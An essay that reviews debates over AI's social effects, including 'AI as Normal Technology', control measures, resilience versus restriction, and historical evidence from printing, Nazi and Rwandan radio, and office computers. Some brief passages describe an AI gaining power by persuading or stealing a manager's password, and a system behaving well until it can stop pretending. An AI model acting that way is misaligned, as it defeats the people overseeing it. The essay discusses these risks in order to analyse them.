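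Medicine has similar problems. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly.

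For the last stage, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economic historian Paul David's work on electricity. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had done little for productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they trained and managed workers.

Three of the four stages take place largely outside AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, the effects on society would still arrive slowly. This answers people who predict a date for mass unemployment from AI test scores. It answers Amodei less well, because he argues that new firms built around AI will put the old ones out of business, and a new firm has no old factory to rebuild, though it would still need licences, customers and a product that works.

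### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think we should worry about power rather than "intelligence", and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but they can change the climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Conversely, an AI system could improve on every test without gaining any power if nobody gave it money, passwords or authority.

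On this view, losing control of AI takes two steps. Capable systems have to acquire a lot of power and then use it against people's interests. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume the first step will happen, so they work on *alignment*, which means getting systems to do what their developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step.

"AI as Normal Technology" borrows most of its methods for controlling AI from computer security and engineering. For example, a company might let an AI system read every invoice but pay only those under $500, and have it stop automatically if it makes too many payments in an hour. These limits would stay the same if the company switched to a more capable model. The paper argues against having a person approve every action, because the person would soon start approving actions without checking them, or the company would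 lose business to a less careful rival. It predicts that more and more jobs will consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

This depends on the system being unable to get the limit raised. If it could talk the accounts manager into changing the rules, or steal her password, it would turn capability into power without anybody deciding to grant it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore relies on their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They doubt that existing tests are good evidence on this question. In one, the most people could lose was a £20 bonus, which would go to charity.

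### Accidents, misuse, misalignment and systemic risk

For accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on markets, with regulation to fill the gaps. They point out that Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety, and that Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which has a reputation for caution. They think safety helped to decide who won, but their evidence comes from a handful of companies in one industry. They also acknowledge that social media companies have arguably neglected safety without losing their customers. It is much harder to show that a news feed made someone depressed than to identify whose car hit a pedestrian.

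They also consider races in which competitors cut corners on safety. Such races are common, and regulators have ended many by making companies pay for the harm they cause. They expect less of a race between countries, because an unsafe medical AI system mostly hurts people in the country that adopts it. They compare this to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons.

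They treat misuse differently, because an attacker wants to cause harm. They mainly argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context the model often lacks. A model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. They conclude that the main defences have to be "downstream", at the places where an attack reaches its target.

The misalignment that concerns Narayanan and Kapoor here is a system causing a catastrophe that nobody intended. The standard example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an organisation would try such a system on small jobs first. If a robot robbed a shop when sent to buy paperclips, its owners would switch it off long before giving it a factory. However, a system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending.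 They regard such deception as an important engineering problem, and say that AI can help detect it.

*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements all but ruled out an impact. It contrasts both with the risk of nuclear war, which it says no amount of measurement will remove. But this distinction is about how we might learn more, and it doesn't tell us how big a risk is or how soon we need to act. If the measurements had shown that YR4 was going to hit, people would have wanted as much time as possible to deflect it. The use of this category is one of six things that the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, criticizes in *AI As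 Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

If AI is normal technology, more attention should go to systemic risks such as inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the press and heavy job losses in particular occupations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these to come from people using AI to pursue their own interests, with AI amplifying existing social instabilities. This is close to Agre's and Toyama's view of technology. It also resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, except that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the damage would threaten humanity's existence.

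### What they clarified in 2025 and 2026

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that powerful technologies regularly have social effects nobody foresaw, such as chatbot users developing delusions. They were correcting the many readers who took "normal" to mean harmless or dull. They also cited Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, who in 2021 forecast what AI would be like by 2026. His technical forecasts were strikingly accurate, but he conceded that his social ones mostly got even the direction wrong. He is only one forecaster, but an unusually good one, so his record supports the claim that social effects are harder to predict than capabilities.

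The guide also separates the essay's two main arguments. The economic argument is that better models won't remove the obstacles to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without solving alignment. Someone can accept either without the other. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could be wrong about everything, especially if AI systems learned to improve themselves.

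They made this distinction clearer on 21 May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of the economy but not of the dangers. They replied that their argument about misuse had never rested on slow diffusion, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy a regulator before it uses a new model, but a criminal attacking it does not. The risk of misuse depends on the *offence–defence balance*, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability.

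This is mostly a clarification, since the 2025 essay also discussed misuse in terms of that balance, but the tone had changed. In 2025 they wrote that advances in finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. A year later they wrote that AI might upset the balance, that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk, and that they did not expect a smooth transition by default. They also acknowledged that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

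Critics of AI threat models can reasonably cite the slow spread of electricity through factories against a forecast of sudden mass unemployment, but it doesn't count against Amodei's fear about biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor don't use it to dispute that fear.

### Models as markets and bureaucracies

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. But Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, expect the effects of large models to differ markedly from those of steam or electric power, and to look more like those of writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

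Each of these condenses what many people know into something others can use. Suppose a flood closes a tin mine. A manufacturer on another continent doesn't need to hear about it, because the price of tin goes up and she buys less. The price leaves out nearly everything about the flood, but it lets millions of people adjust to the shortage. Government statistics do something similar for officials who will never meet the people they govern. On this view, a large language model is a summary of an enormous amount of human writing, so someone who asks it for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

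Extending that example shows how the two views differ. Suppose an employer gets 200 applications for a job. A thoughtful covering letter used to take an evening to write, so it helped her judge who wanted the job. Now every applicant can produce one in a minute, the letters all look alike, and she starts relying on recommendations from people she knows, which benefits applicants with good connections. No firm had to reorganise for this to happen, and nobody could have discovered it by testing how well the model writes. In Narayanan and Kapoor's stages, this would look like early adoption for a mundane task, but in Farrell and colleagues' terms, a means of communication between employers and strangers has stopped working.

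The two views also explain delay differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe obstacles, such as unreliable products and old habits. Farrell, in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, attributes delay to the social changes that a technology requires and to political struggles over who will benefit from them. He complains that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, offer few specific arguments about the possible social consequences. That's fair, but Farrell and colleagues don't predict much either. They think models could make culture more uniform, because models work best on whatever is common in their training data, or more varied, if people design them to combine different perspectives. Farrell admits that the social sciences are nowhere near ready to study the subject properly.

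Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize preparing for shocks, while Farrell and colleagues emphasize building new institutions. Print eventually got editors and libel laws, and financial markets got deposit insurance and a securities regulator, but Farrell and colleagues point out that people had to fight for these over a long time. They expect a similar struggle between people who write and the companies whose models distribute what they have learned from that writing. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and suggest that regulators could oversee compulsory negotiations between publishers and AI companies.

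The weakest part of Farrell and colleagues' view is their confidence that large models are not agents. In March 2025 they allowed that other kinds of AI might one day become agents, but thought such systems were very far from human abilities. By May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and several co-authors described mounting evidence that teams of AI agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. We learn less about a model by comparing it to a market once a company has given it tools and left it to do a job.

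### Starting from the harm

Both views imply that we should look beyond the model, but neither provides a procedure for doing so. Chen and Metcalf suggest that policymakers ask what systems surround the technology, what problem it can actually solve, and what inequalities of power are involved.

Their example for the first question is SepsisWatch, a program at Duke University Hospital that does much the same job as Epic's tool. Its designers considered how doctors diagnose sepsis, but not the nurses who would do most of the work of using it. It succeeded largely because the nurses and other staff found new ways to pass on its warnings and deal with the disruption it caused. A hospital that used the same software without such staff might get much worse results.

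For the second question, they describe an app that American home carers had to use after 2016 so that officials could track where they were and what they did. The app was supposed to prevent fraud and wasted time, but much of a carer's work doesn't divide into tasks, and many carers felt that they were under suspicion and that the app made their jobs harder. The third question concerns people whom nobody in the discussion represents. To stop a chatbot from producing abuse, OpenAI needed labelled examples of it, so it hired a firm whose poorly paid workers in Kenya had to read descriptions of sexual violence. This protected users partly by moving the harm to those workers.

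Another Knight Institute essay goes further and reverses the usual order of a threat model. It distinguishes hazards, which might cause harm in future, from harms, which have already happened. Developers usually start from a hazard, such as a dangerous capability, and work forwards. The essay proposes that governments start from a harm and work backwards through everything that contributed to it, including data, models, working practices and staff training, before choosing where to intervene. After Hurricane Katrina, for instance, the United States spent $14.5 billion on flood defences around New Orleans. But the poor state of public services had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths, and better flood defences do not improve those services.

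This is good advice for harms people have already seen. It is harder to follow for a harm that has never happened, because someone has to imagine it first, and the obvious way to do that is to ask what new systems might be able to do. The advice also differs less from existing practice than it seems to, since Meta's safety framework already starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to their causes. The essay's more distinctive proposal is to involve outside experts in deciding where to act. It argues that companies lack the knowledge and independence to manage these risks alone.

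### A phishing attack at each point of intervention

Bernardi and colleagues describe a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to trick the staff of a weapons company. The example is a useful test because Narayanan and Kapoor discuss almost the same attack. The criminal searches social media for employees, picks those who have revealed the most about themselves, and has a model write each of them a personal message. Some type their passwords into a fake website, and he uses the passwords to get into the company's systems.

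The earliest place to intervene is the training data. Removing every known phishing email would achieve little, since a model can learn to write a friendly, convincing message from millions of innocent ones. Removing data is more promising where the dangerous knowledge is narrow. The Knight Institute essay on hazards and harms cites research by O'Brien and colleagues suggesting that changes to the data can be highly effective against certain harms from models that anyone can download.

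The developer could also train the model to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will stop some casual criminals but few serious ones, because each request looks innocent by itself. A model that refused to write any persuasive email to a named employee would also refuse to write ordinary sales emails.

The company that runs the model as a service has access to more information than the model does. It might notice that one user has requested 300 messages to people at the same firm, and suspend the account. But no such company monitors a criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer.

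According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the most effective defences include email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, secure operating systems and staff training. People developed these to stop human criminals, and they don't depend on knowing who or what wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on how the attack works, and don't cite a trial comparing these defences with restrictions on models.

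The target company can also change how it works, for example by requiring a second person to phone the supplier on a number already on file before approving any large payment. Chen and Metcalf's questions are most useful here. A clerk who has had the training may still pay at once if the message seems to come from a director who shouts at people for delays. In that firm, protecting clerks who question an order might prevent more fraud than more training would.

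Lastly, governments can change who bears the loss. If banks have to refund their customers, they have more reason to hold suspicious payments for a day, even if the delay annoys customers.

To compare these measures using invented numbers, suppose the criminal sends 10,000 messages. Without AI, 5 percent get past the filters, 4 percent of the people who receive one enter their password, a quarter of the passwords work, and a fifth of the break-ins lead to a fraudulent payment. AI makes the messages more varied and personal, so 10 percent get past the filters and 12 percent of the people who receive one enter their password.

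| Situation | Messages delivered | Passwords entered | Break-ins | Fraudulent payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 500 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| AI | 1,000 | 120 | 30 | 6 |
| AI, but refusals halve the number of messages | 500 | 60 | 15 | 3 |
| AI, and only 1 percent of stolen passwords work | 1,000 | 120 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| The same, with ten times as many messages | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12 | 2.4 |

The fourth row shows what might happen if the firm gave its staff security keys, small devices that log in only to the genuine website. Even a perfectly written email would then gain the criminal almost nothing, because the stolen password would be useless. With these numbers, the keys more than offset the effect of AI, and they work just as well if he switches to a different model.

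But AI also makes messages easy to produce in bulk, and in the last row the added volume raises the number of payments above where it started. The firm would need another measure, such as the telephone check, to bring it down again. The row above is also less reassuring if the criminal wants weapons designs instead of money, because a single break-in may then be enough. An average of 1.2 break-ins means roughly a 70 percent chance of at least one.

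### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor generalise from cases like this to a policy of resilience, which means improving a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. The alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI. It includes licences for developers, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models. (A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.)

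The sociotechnical account includes several objections to nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can build powerful AI. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. Any barrier would therefore need constant strengthening. It would also leave a few companies in control of the technology, and if thousands of products depended on one model, a single flaw would affect them all, much as worms spread through the many computers running Windows in the 2000s.

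Kapoor and Narayanan also object on grounds of liberty. In 2025 they argued that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people based on disputed beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They develop this argument in their 2026 essay, where they call a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the usual democratic process. They give the example of the United States, which once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. The government later abandoned most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan say extraordinary measures might still be justified but need a stronger case.

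Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws about harms that AI is already causing, such as deepfakes, as a review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, notes. They themselves want governments to require more transparency from developers and to regulate how people use AI in risky settings. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, denies that gradual effects would make AI comparable to earlier technologies. But it accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, because the West can't safely slow down its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

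### When the defences come too late

Resilience takes time to build, and attackers may act before it is in place. Bernardi and colleagues also favour helping society adapt, but they stress that adaptation usually needs deliberate planning and effort. Their example is road deaths among British pedestrians, which fell partly because people worked to reduce them, though the decline took many years and many pedestrians died in that time.

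Open-weight models make the problem worse. If a company finds that criminals are abusing a model on its servers, it can close their accounts or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it cannot take them back, because anyone may have a copy. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated in 2026 that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. They use this to argue that restrictions gain little time, but it also means defenders have little time.

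A delay of a few months can still matter. Suppose a new model can break into software that many hospitals use, a public model will match it in 4 months, and the hospitals need 24 months to replace the software. They will be exposed for 20 months. A restriction that delays the public model by 6 months reduces this to 14. Spending enough to halve the replacement time reduces it to 8, and doing both reduces it to 2. But if the hospitals don't start replacing the software until the attacks begin, they will be exposed for the full 24 months no matter how long a restriction delays the public model. A restriction is therefore most useful when somebody uses the delay to fix the weakness, and the two policies can support each other more than the debate between their advocates suggests.

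It is far from certain that anybody would use it. Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience requires lawmakers, agencies, companies and local bodies to work together, and that the American federal government is not known for doing this well. By contrast, a president can restrict a model with a single order. They regard the government's weakness as a reason to improve ordinary government, and in the long run they are surely right. But it is also a serious objection to their policy, which relies on the institutions whose failures they describe.

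### What each side loses if it is wrong

If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, it will probably be because capable systems can acquire power that nobody meant to give them, or because attackers gain a lasting advantage. By then, a government that had taken their advice would have encouraged open models and competition between developers. They admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they advise proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. Governments can reverse subsidies and regulations, but they can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded, and in the worst case the loss would be permanent.

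If the advocates of restriction are wrong, society loses the benefits of wider access, and small organisations may lack the tools to defend themselves while hostile states train their own models. Independent researchers can't examine the most important models, and a few companies and officials gain much control over what other people may build and publish. A government can in principle lift a restriction, as the United States did with encryption, but people who have acquired that much power may not want to give it up. And if someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions could fail quickly, with few other defences in place.

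Some measures are worth taking on either view. Narayanan and Kapoor list early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, research on how criminals actually use AI, and help for organizations that can't afford their own defenses. If the danger turns out to be small, a government that paid for these measures will have wasted some money, but its hospitals will still be better protected against attacks.

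## Evidence from printing, radio and office computers

How much a government can rely on measures like these depends on how much institutions can change a technology's effects on society. Both sides of the AI debate cite history on this point, often in a sentence or two about Gutenberg or Hitler's broadcasts. Researchers have studied a few of these cases closely enough to check whether the same technology had the same effect in different places.

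### Eisenstein and her critics

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, and over the next fifty years the price of books fell by about two thirds. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case that printing transformed European thought, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes usually added mistakes when they copied tables of planetary positions, so the tables got worse with repeated copying. Printers could correct a text between editions and sell identical pages to readers in different countries. By the 1560s the young astronomer Tycho Brahe could check tables based on Ptolemy and on Copernicus against the sky, and find that both were wrong. Eisenstein insisted that she had called the press *an* agent of change, not the only one.

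Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early readers had little reason to trust print. Piracy was common. Galileo published his first telescope discoveries in 1610, and that same year a printer in Frankfurt brought out an unauthorised edition with poor copies of his pictures of the Moon. Johns thought that printed books became reliable only because printers, booksellers and officials spent generations making them so. His argument is sociotechnical because it credits institutions with the reliability that Eisenstein attributed largely to the printing press.

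Other critics doubted that the press explained the Reformation. Robert Scribner pointed out that most Germans in the 1520s couldn't read, and heard about Luther from preachers and neighbours. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin thought printing had mattered enormously, but called it "ridiculous" to say it had produced the Reformation.

Such disputes are hard to settle with examples, because nobody can observe how the sixteenth century would have gone without the printing press. Economists have tried to address this by comparing cities that had a press with cities that didn't.

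### Printing and the growth of cities

Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, identified 205 European cities where printers had set up by 1500, about one in nine of the cities in his data. There are no figures for income by city in this period, so he used population, reasoning that people moved to towns that were doing well. He allowed for each city's size, its access to the sea or a river, and whether it had a university, among other things. Printing cities had not grown significantly faster than similar cities in the fifteenth century. Between 1500 and 1600 they grew faster, and ended up about 21 percent larger than if they had grown at the same rate as those cities.

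Printers might have chosen cities that were going to grow anyway. To address this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had his press. Good type required a particular mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and the method for casting it was a trade secret until instructions were published in 1540. Most early printers had trained under Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices, and they tended to stay once they found a town with a backer and enough customers. Cities close to Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early, whatever their prospects. Distance from Mainz had no clear relationship with growth before printing spread, but afterwards the nearer cities grew faster. If printing is the only reason for that change, distance can serve as an instrument, the economists' term for a source of variation in which cities got a press that is unrelated to which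 would have prospered anyway.

Using this method, Dittmar estimated that an early press made a city about 78 percent larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been. As a check, Dittmar also tried distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris and Venice, none of which gave a significant result. But the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 percent to about 215 percent. The study is therefore much better evidence that printing helped cities than of how much it helped.

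The average also covers a wide range of results across countries. The table below uses Dittmar's simpler comparison by country, which doesn't adjust for other differences between cities. It converts his logarithmic figures to percentages, which show how much larger the printing cities were in 1600 than they would have been if they had grown like the others.

| Country (modern borders) | Early printing cities | Other cities | Extra growth of printing cities, 1500–1600 |
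|---|---|---|---|
| England | 2 | 38 | 159% |
| Spain | 19 | 55 | 67% |
| Belgium | 8 | 15 | 21% |
| France | 21 | 28 | 17% |
| Germany | 27 | 53 | 4% |
| Italy | 34 | 62 | 2% |
| Netherlands | 9 | 17 | −17% |
| All 14 countries studied | 135 | 319 | 22% |

The English figure means little because it comes from two cities, one of them London. Germany and Italy matter more because they had 45 percent of the early printing cities. Printing cities there grew hardly faster than their neighbours.

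War is part of the explanation. Catholics and Protestants fought over the Netherlands for much of the sixteenth century, and Leiden lost a third of its people when Spanish forces besieged it. The worst came later in Germany, during the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, when press output fell by roughly 80 percent. Dittmar connects these wars to printing because printed propaganda had helped to spread the religious division behind them, so the press may have both made a city richer and contributed to the conflict that ruined it.

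The other big difference was between cities with and without ports. In cities without a port, the estimated benefit of early printing was about 10 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. In ports it was many times larger, although this estimate depends on only 16 ports with presses. Dittmar thinks this is because merchants could use what the printers sold. The first known printed mathematics textbook, published in Treviso in 1478, was for young men going into trade, and hundreds of manuals on exchange rates, interest and bookkeeping followed. Living near a press mattered because books were expensive to move. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

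The press had a sizeable average effect across very different cities, which counts against the view that context decides everything. But the evidence also counts against inferring the effect from the machine alone. An unusually shrewd observer in 1460, told that books were about to become cheap, might have guessed that trading cities would gain most, but probably not that the Dutch printing cities would fall behind their neighbours.

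Dittmar also calculates that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 percent of all European city growth in the sixteenth century. He assumes that printing cities did not grow by drawing people away from other cities, and offers some evidence for this. Comparisons between places can also miss effects that every place shares. If a manual printed in Venice improved bookkeeping both there and in a town with no press, the study would count only the difference between the two places.

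### Presses and the Reformation

*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014) used distance from Mainz to test whether cities with presses were more likely to become Protestant. The working paper (Rubin 2011) covers 756 cities. In a simple comparison, 30 percent of the cities with early presses were Protestant by 1600, compared with 35 percent of the others.

That comparison is misleading because the Church was one of the printers' best customers. It bought printed indulgences, prayer books and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Cities with a bishop were therefore more likely to attract a press, but they were also less likely to become Protestant. When Rubin controlled for bishops, location and other differences, he estimated that an early press raised the chance that a city would be Protestant by 0.1 percentage points in 1530, 9.4 points in 1560 and 11 points in 1600. When he also used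 distance from Mainz as an instrument for having an early press, the estimated increases were 52.1, 43.6 and 28.7 points.

The gap between 0.1 and 52.1 points shows that the claim of a large early effect from the press depends almost entirely on the instrument. There is good reason to use one, because the data don't show how many people in each city could read before printing arrived. But the result is only reliable if the method is right, and a different statistical technique gave weaker results, including a slightly negative one for 1600 that could easily be due to chance. Rubin's published abstract gives only the figure for 1600, which it puts at 29 points or more.

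Even if the estimates are right, they apply only where cities differed in religion. Rubin had to drop Italy, Spain, Portugal, England and Scandinavia from his main calculations because all the cities in each ended up on the same side of the Reformation. These omitted places are some of the best evidence for the sociotechnical account, because they suggest that the number of cities with presses was a poor predictor of a country's religion. By Dittmar's count, Italy had 56 such cities by 1500 and Germany had 40, yet Italy stayed Catholic. Denmark had two and Sweden had one, and both became Lutheran under kings who wanted control of the Church and its property.

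Presses also worked for whoever paid for them. Cologne published more books than any other German-speaking city in the 1470s and 1480s, and it remained Catholic. In a digitised collection of German religious pamphlets from 1560 to 1600, the most productive city was Ingolstadt, a Catholic stronghold in Bavaria. (The collection belongs to the Bavarian state library, which may have kept more of the local output.)

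The number of printers also made a difference. A nervous council or a pious owner could keep Luther's work out of print in a city with one printing firm, but this was harder where five firms needed the business. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a reposted column about more than 190 cities and towns, reports that places with more printing firms on the eve of the Reformation later produced more Protestant works. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for how much each city had printed before then, and on what subjects.

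Outside Christian Europe the press often had much less effect. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by about 1500, but nobody opened a press there for books in Turkish until the 1720s. Some economists argue that the delay arose because the sultans relied on religious authorities who stood to lose from printing, while other scholars point to weak demand and the difficulty of setting Arabic script in type. On any of these explanations, the press had little effect for more than two centuries because the society around it had no use for it or didn't want it.

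### German radio before and after 1933

Radio's effects are easier to isolate than printing's, because reception depends partly on hills and transmitters that listeners don't choose. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared parts of Germany with better and worse reception before and after Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Over that period, control of radio passed from the Nazis' opponents to the Nazis.

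| Period | Who controlled political broadcasting | What happened where reception was better |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 to 1932 | Governments of the Weimar Republic, which gave the Nazis little airtime | Support for the Nazis grew more slowly |
| February and March 1933 | Hitler's new government, before the last competitive election | The earlier effect reversed |
| Consolidation of the dictatorship | The Nazis | More people joined the party |
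| Established Nazi rule | The Nazis | More antisemitic acts and denunciations of Jews, but only in some places |

A laboratory test of a radio set would have given the same result in 1930 as in 1934. Before 1933, someone looking at several years of elections could have correctly concluded that radio hurt the Nazis, but that finding would soon have stopped being useful. The Weimar governments had kept broadcasting under close state control, partly to protect the republic, so Hitler inherited a system in which a government could decide what everyone heard. This is a warning to anyone who wants to make AI safer by concentrating control of it, because that control may later pass to other people.

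Adena and colleagues also found that the effect of antisemitic propaganda depended on the audience. Nazi radio was most effective in places with a long history of hostility to Jews, which they identified from evidence such as medieval pogroms and votes for antisemitic parties before the First World War. Where there was little such history, it had the opposite effect, and people with better reception were less likely to turn on their Jewish neighbours.

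This fits Agre's and Toyama's idea that technology amplifies what people already want. It counts against a simple version of the direct-effects account, in which more propaganda increases belief everywhere. But it gives little reason to think the total harm was small. Local resistance could reduce denunciations in a tolerant town, but it did not stop the national government from deporting that town's Jews.

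The study also shows that an analyst can make useful predictions from context. Someone who knew who ran the stations and how people in a district felt about Jews could have predicted which way the broadcasts would push them.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In July 1993 a private radio station called RTLM, backed by Hutu extremists close to the government, began broadcasting in Rwanda. It mixed popular music with hatred of the Tutsi minority. When the genocide began in April 1994, it urged its listeners to kill. At least half a million people died in about a hundred days.

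*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much of the killing was due to the station. Rwanda's hills made the estimate possible, as Yanagizawa (2009) explains in an early version of the paper. A hill can block the signal to one village while another village a few miles away receives it. If the two are otherwise similar, and more people from the second took part in the killing, the broadcasts are a likely reason. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted for genocide in each village. This measure is imperfect, because a village where no Tutsi survived would have fewer witnesses, but no better one covers the whole country.

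Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or roughly 10 percent of the overall violence. More ordinary civilians and militia members took part where people could hear it. The broadcasts also increased killing in villages that couldn't receive them, because people in neighbouring villages could. For militia violence, he estimates that this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

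In the 2009 version, Yanagizawa treats each broadcast as a public signal about the value of violence. A man who hears the station call for killing may learn that the authorities approve, that his neighbours have heard the same call, and that he is likely to be joining a crowd. This theory can explain why people responded even if the station changed nobody's feelings about the Tutsi. The broadcasts have this effect because a government and its militias back them. If someone without that backing had read the same script on air, listeners would have learned much less about what would happen to them if they killed someone or refused.

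These terrible numbers show that a medium can do more than reflect the society around it. American officials considered jamming the station in May 1994 and decided it would be expensive and ineffective. If the estimate is right, jamming it early enough could have kept tens of thousands of people from taking part. But by the same estimate, the radio accounts for only about 10 percent of the violence. More than 450,000 other perpetrators had reasons to take part that did not depend on hearing the station or living near people who did.

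The political scientist Scott Straus argued that the broadcasts mattered only because of the wider violence around them, including a civil war and orders from officials. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* comments that Yanagizawa's method can't disprove this. Yanagizawa compares villages that differed in radio reception but had the same national government, war and militias. He can therefore estimate what the radio added under those conditions, but not what it would have added in a country at peace.

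Straus's argument and the estimate are therefore compatible. In threat-model terms, someone had the capability, access to a transmitter and the will to use it, and the people who would normally have provided the social response were organising the killing. The Rwandan study shows how bad the effects of radio can be when every safeguard has failed, but the German study is better evidence that those effects vary with the setting.

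### Computers, dynamos and paper

Many people expected large benefits from office computers, but these were slow to appear. American companies spent heavily on computers in the 1970s and 1980s, yet labour productivity grew at only about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, roughly half the rate of the previous 25 years. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and economists began to call this the productivity paradox. Dittmar and LISNews' *Information technology and economic change* both point out that economists have likewise found no sign of the printing press in economy-wide productivity figures.

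Paul David offered an explanation in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), which Narayanan and Kapoor draw on to argue that AI will spread slowly. In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors of a cramped building. The first owners to buy electric power mostly replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left everything else alone, so they saved little besides some fuel.

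The bigger savings came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-story factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one for repairs without stopping the rest. Few would tear down a working factory, so most waited until the old one wore out. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1920, shortly before manufacturing productivity began to rise quickly.

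David published his dynamo comparison when the computer figures were still poor, which makes it more impressive than most historical analogies. Productivity growth picked up five years later, ran at nearly 3 percent a year for about a decade, and then slowed again. The comparison was a good guide to the delay and the boom that followed, but not to how long the boom would last. David also warned against taking the parallel too literally.

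Another explanation for part of the paradox is that companies didn't yet have many computers. In standard growth accounting, a type of equipment's contribution to growth is roughly its share of national income multiplied by the growth rate of its stock. If computers earn 1 percent of national income and companies increase their stock by 20 percent a year, computers add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which is easy to miss when other causes have reduced growth by more than a point. On this account, much of the delay would have happened even if every office had reorganised immediately.

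Later research shows that organisation mattered as well. After 1995 productivity grew faster in the United States than in Western Europe, although companies in both places could buy the same computers. To find out why, Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2012) studied workplaces in Britain. Those owned by American multinationals got more out of their computers than those owned by other multinationals or by British firms. The same was true of British workplaces that Americans had taken over. The researchers linked the difference to the way American firms hired, promoted and dismissed people. This resembles Eric Trist's comparison of two coal faces.

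Rob Kling's favourite examples were on a smaller scale. Around 1990 the accounting and consulting firm Price Waterhouse bought 10,000 copies of Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and discussions, so that its consultants could pool what they knew. Wanda Orlikowski, who studied the firm, found that the technical staff used it a lot but most junior consultants hardly used it. The firm either promoted its juniors or dismissed them, so a young consultant who shared her best ideas was helping her rivals. She also couldn't bill a client for the hours she spent learning the program. Tax specialists in Washington were keener, because they could use it to send their advice around the firm and get noticed.

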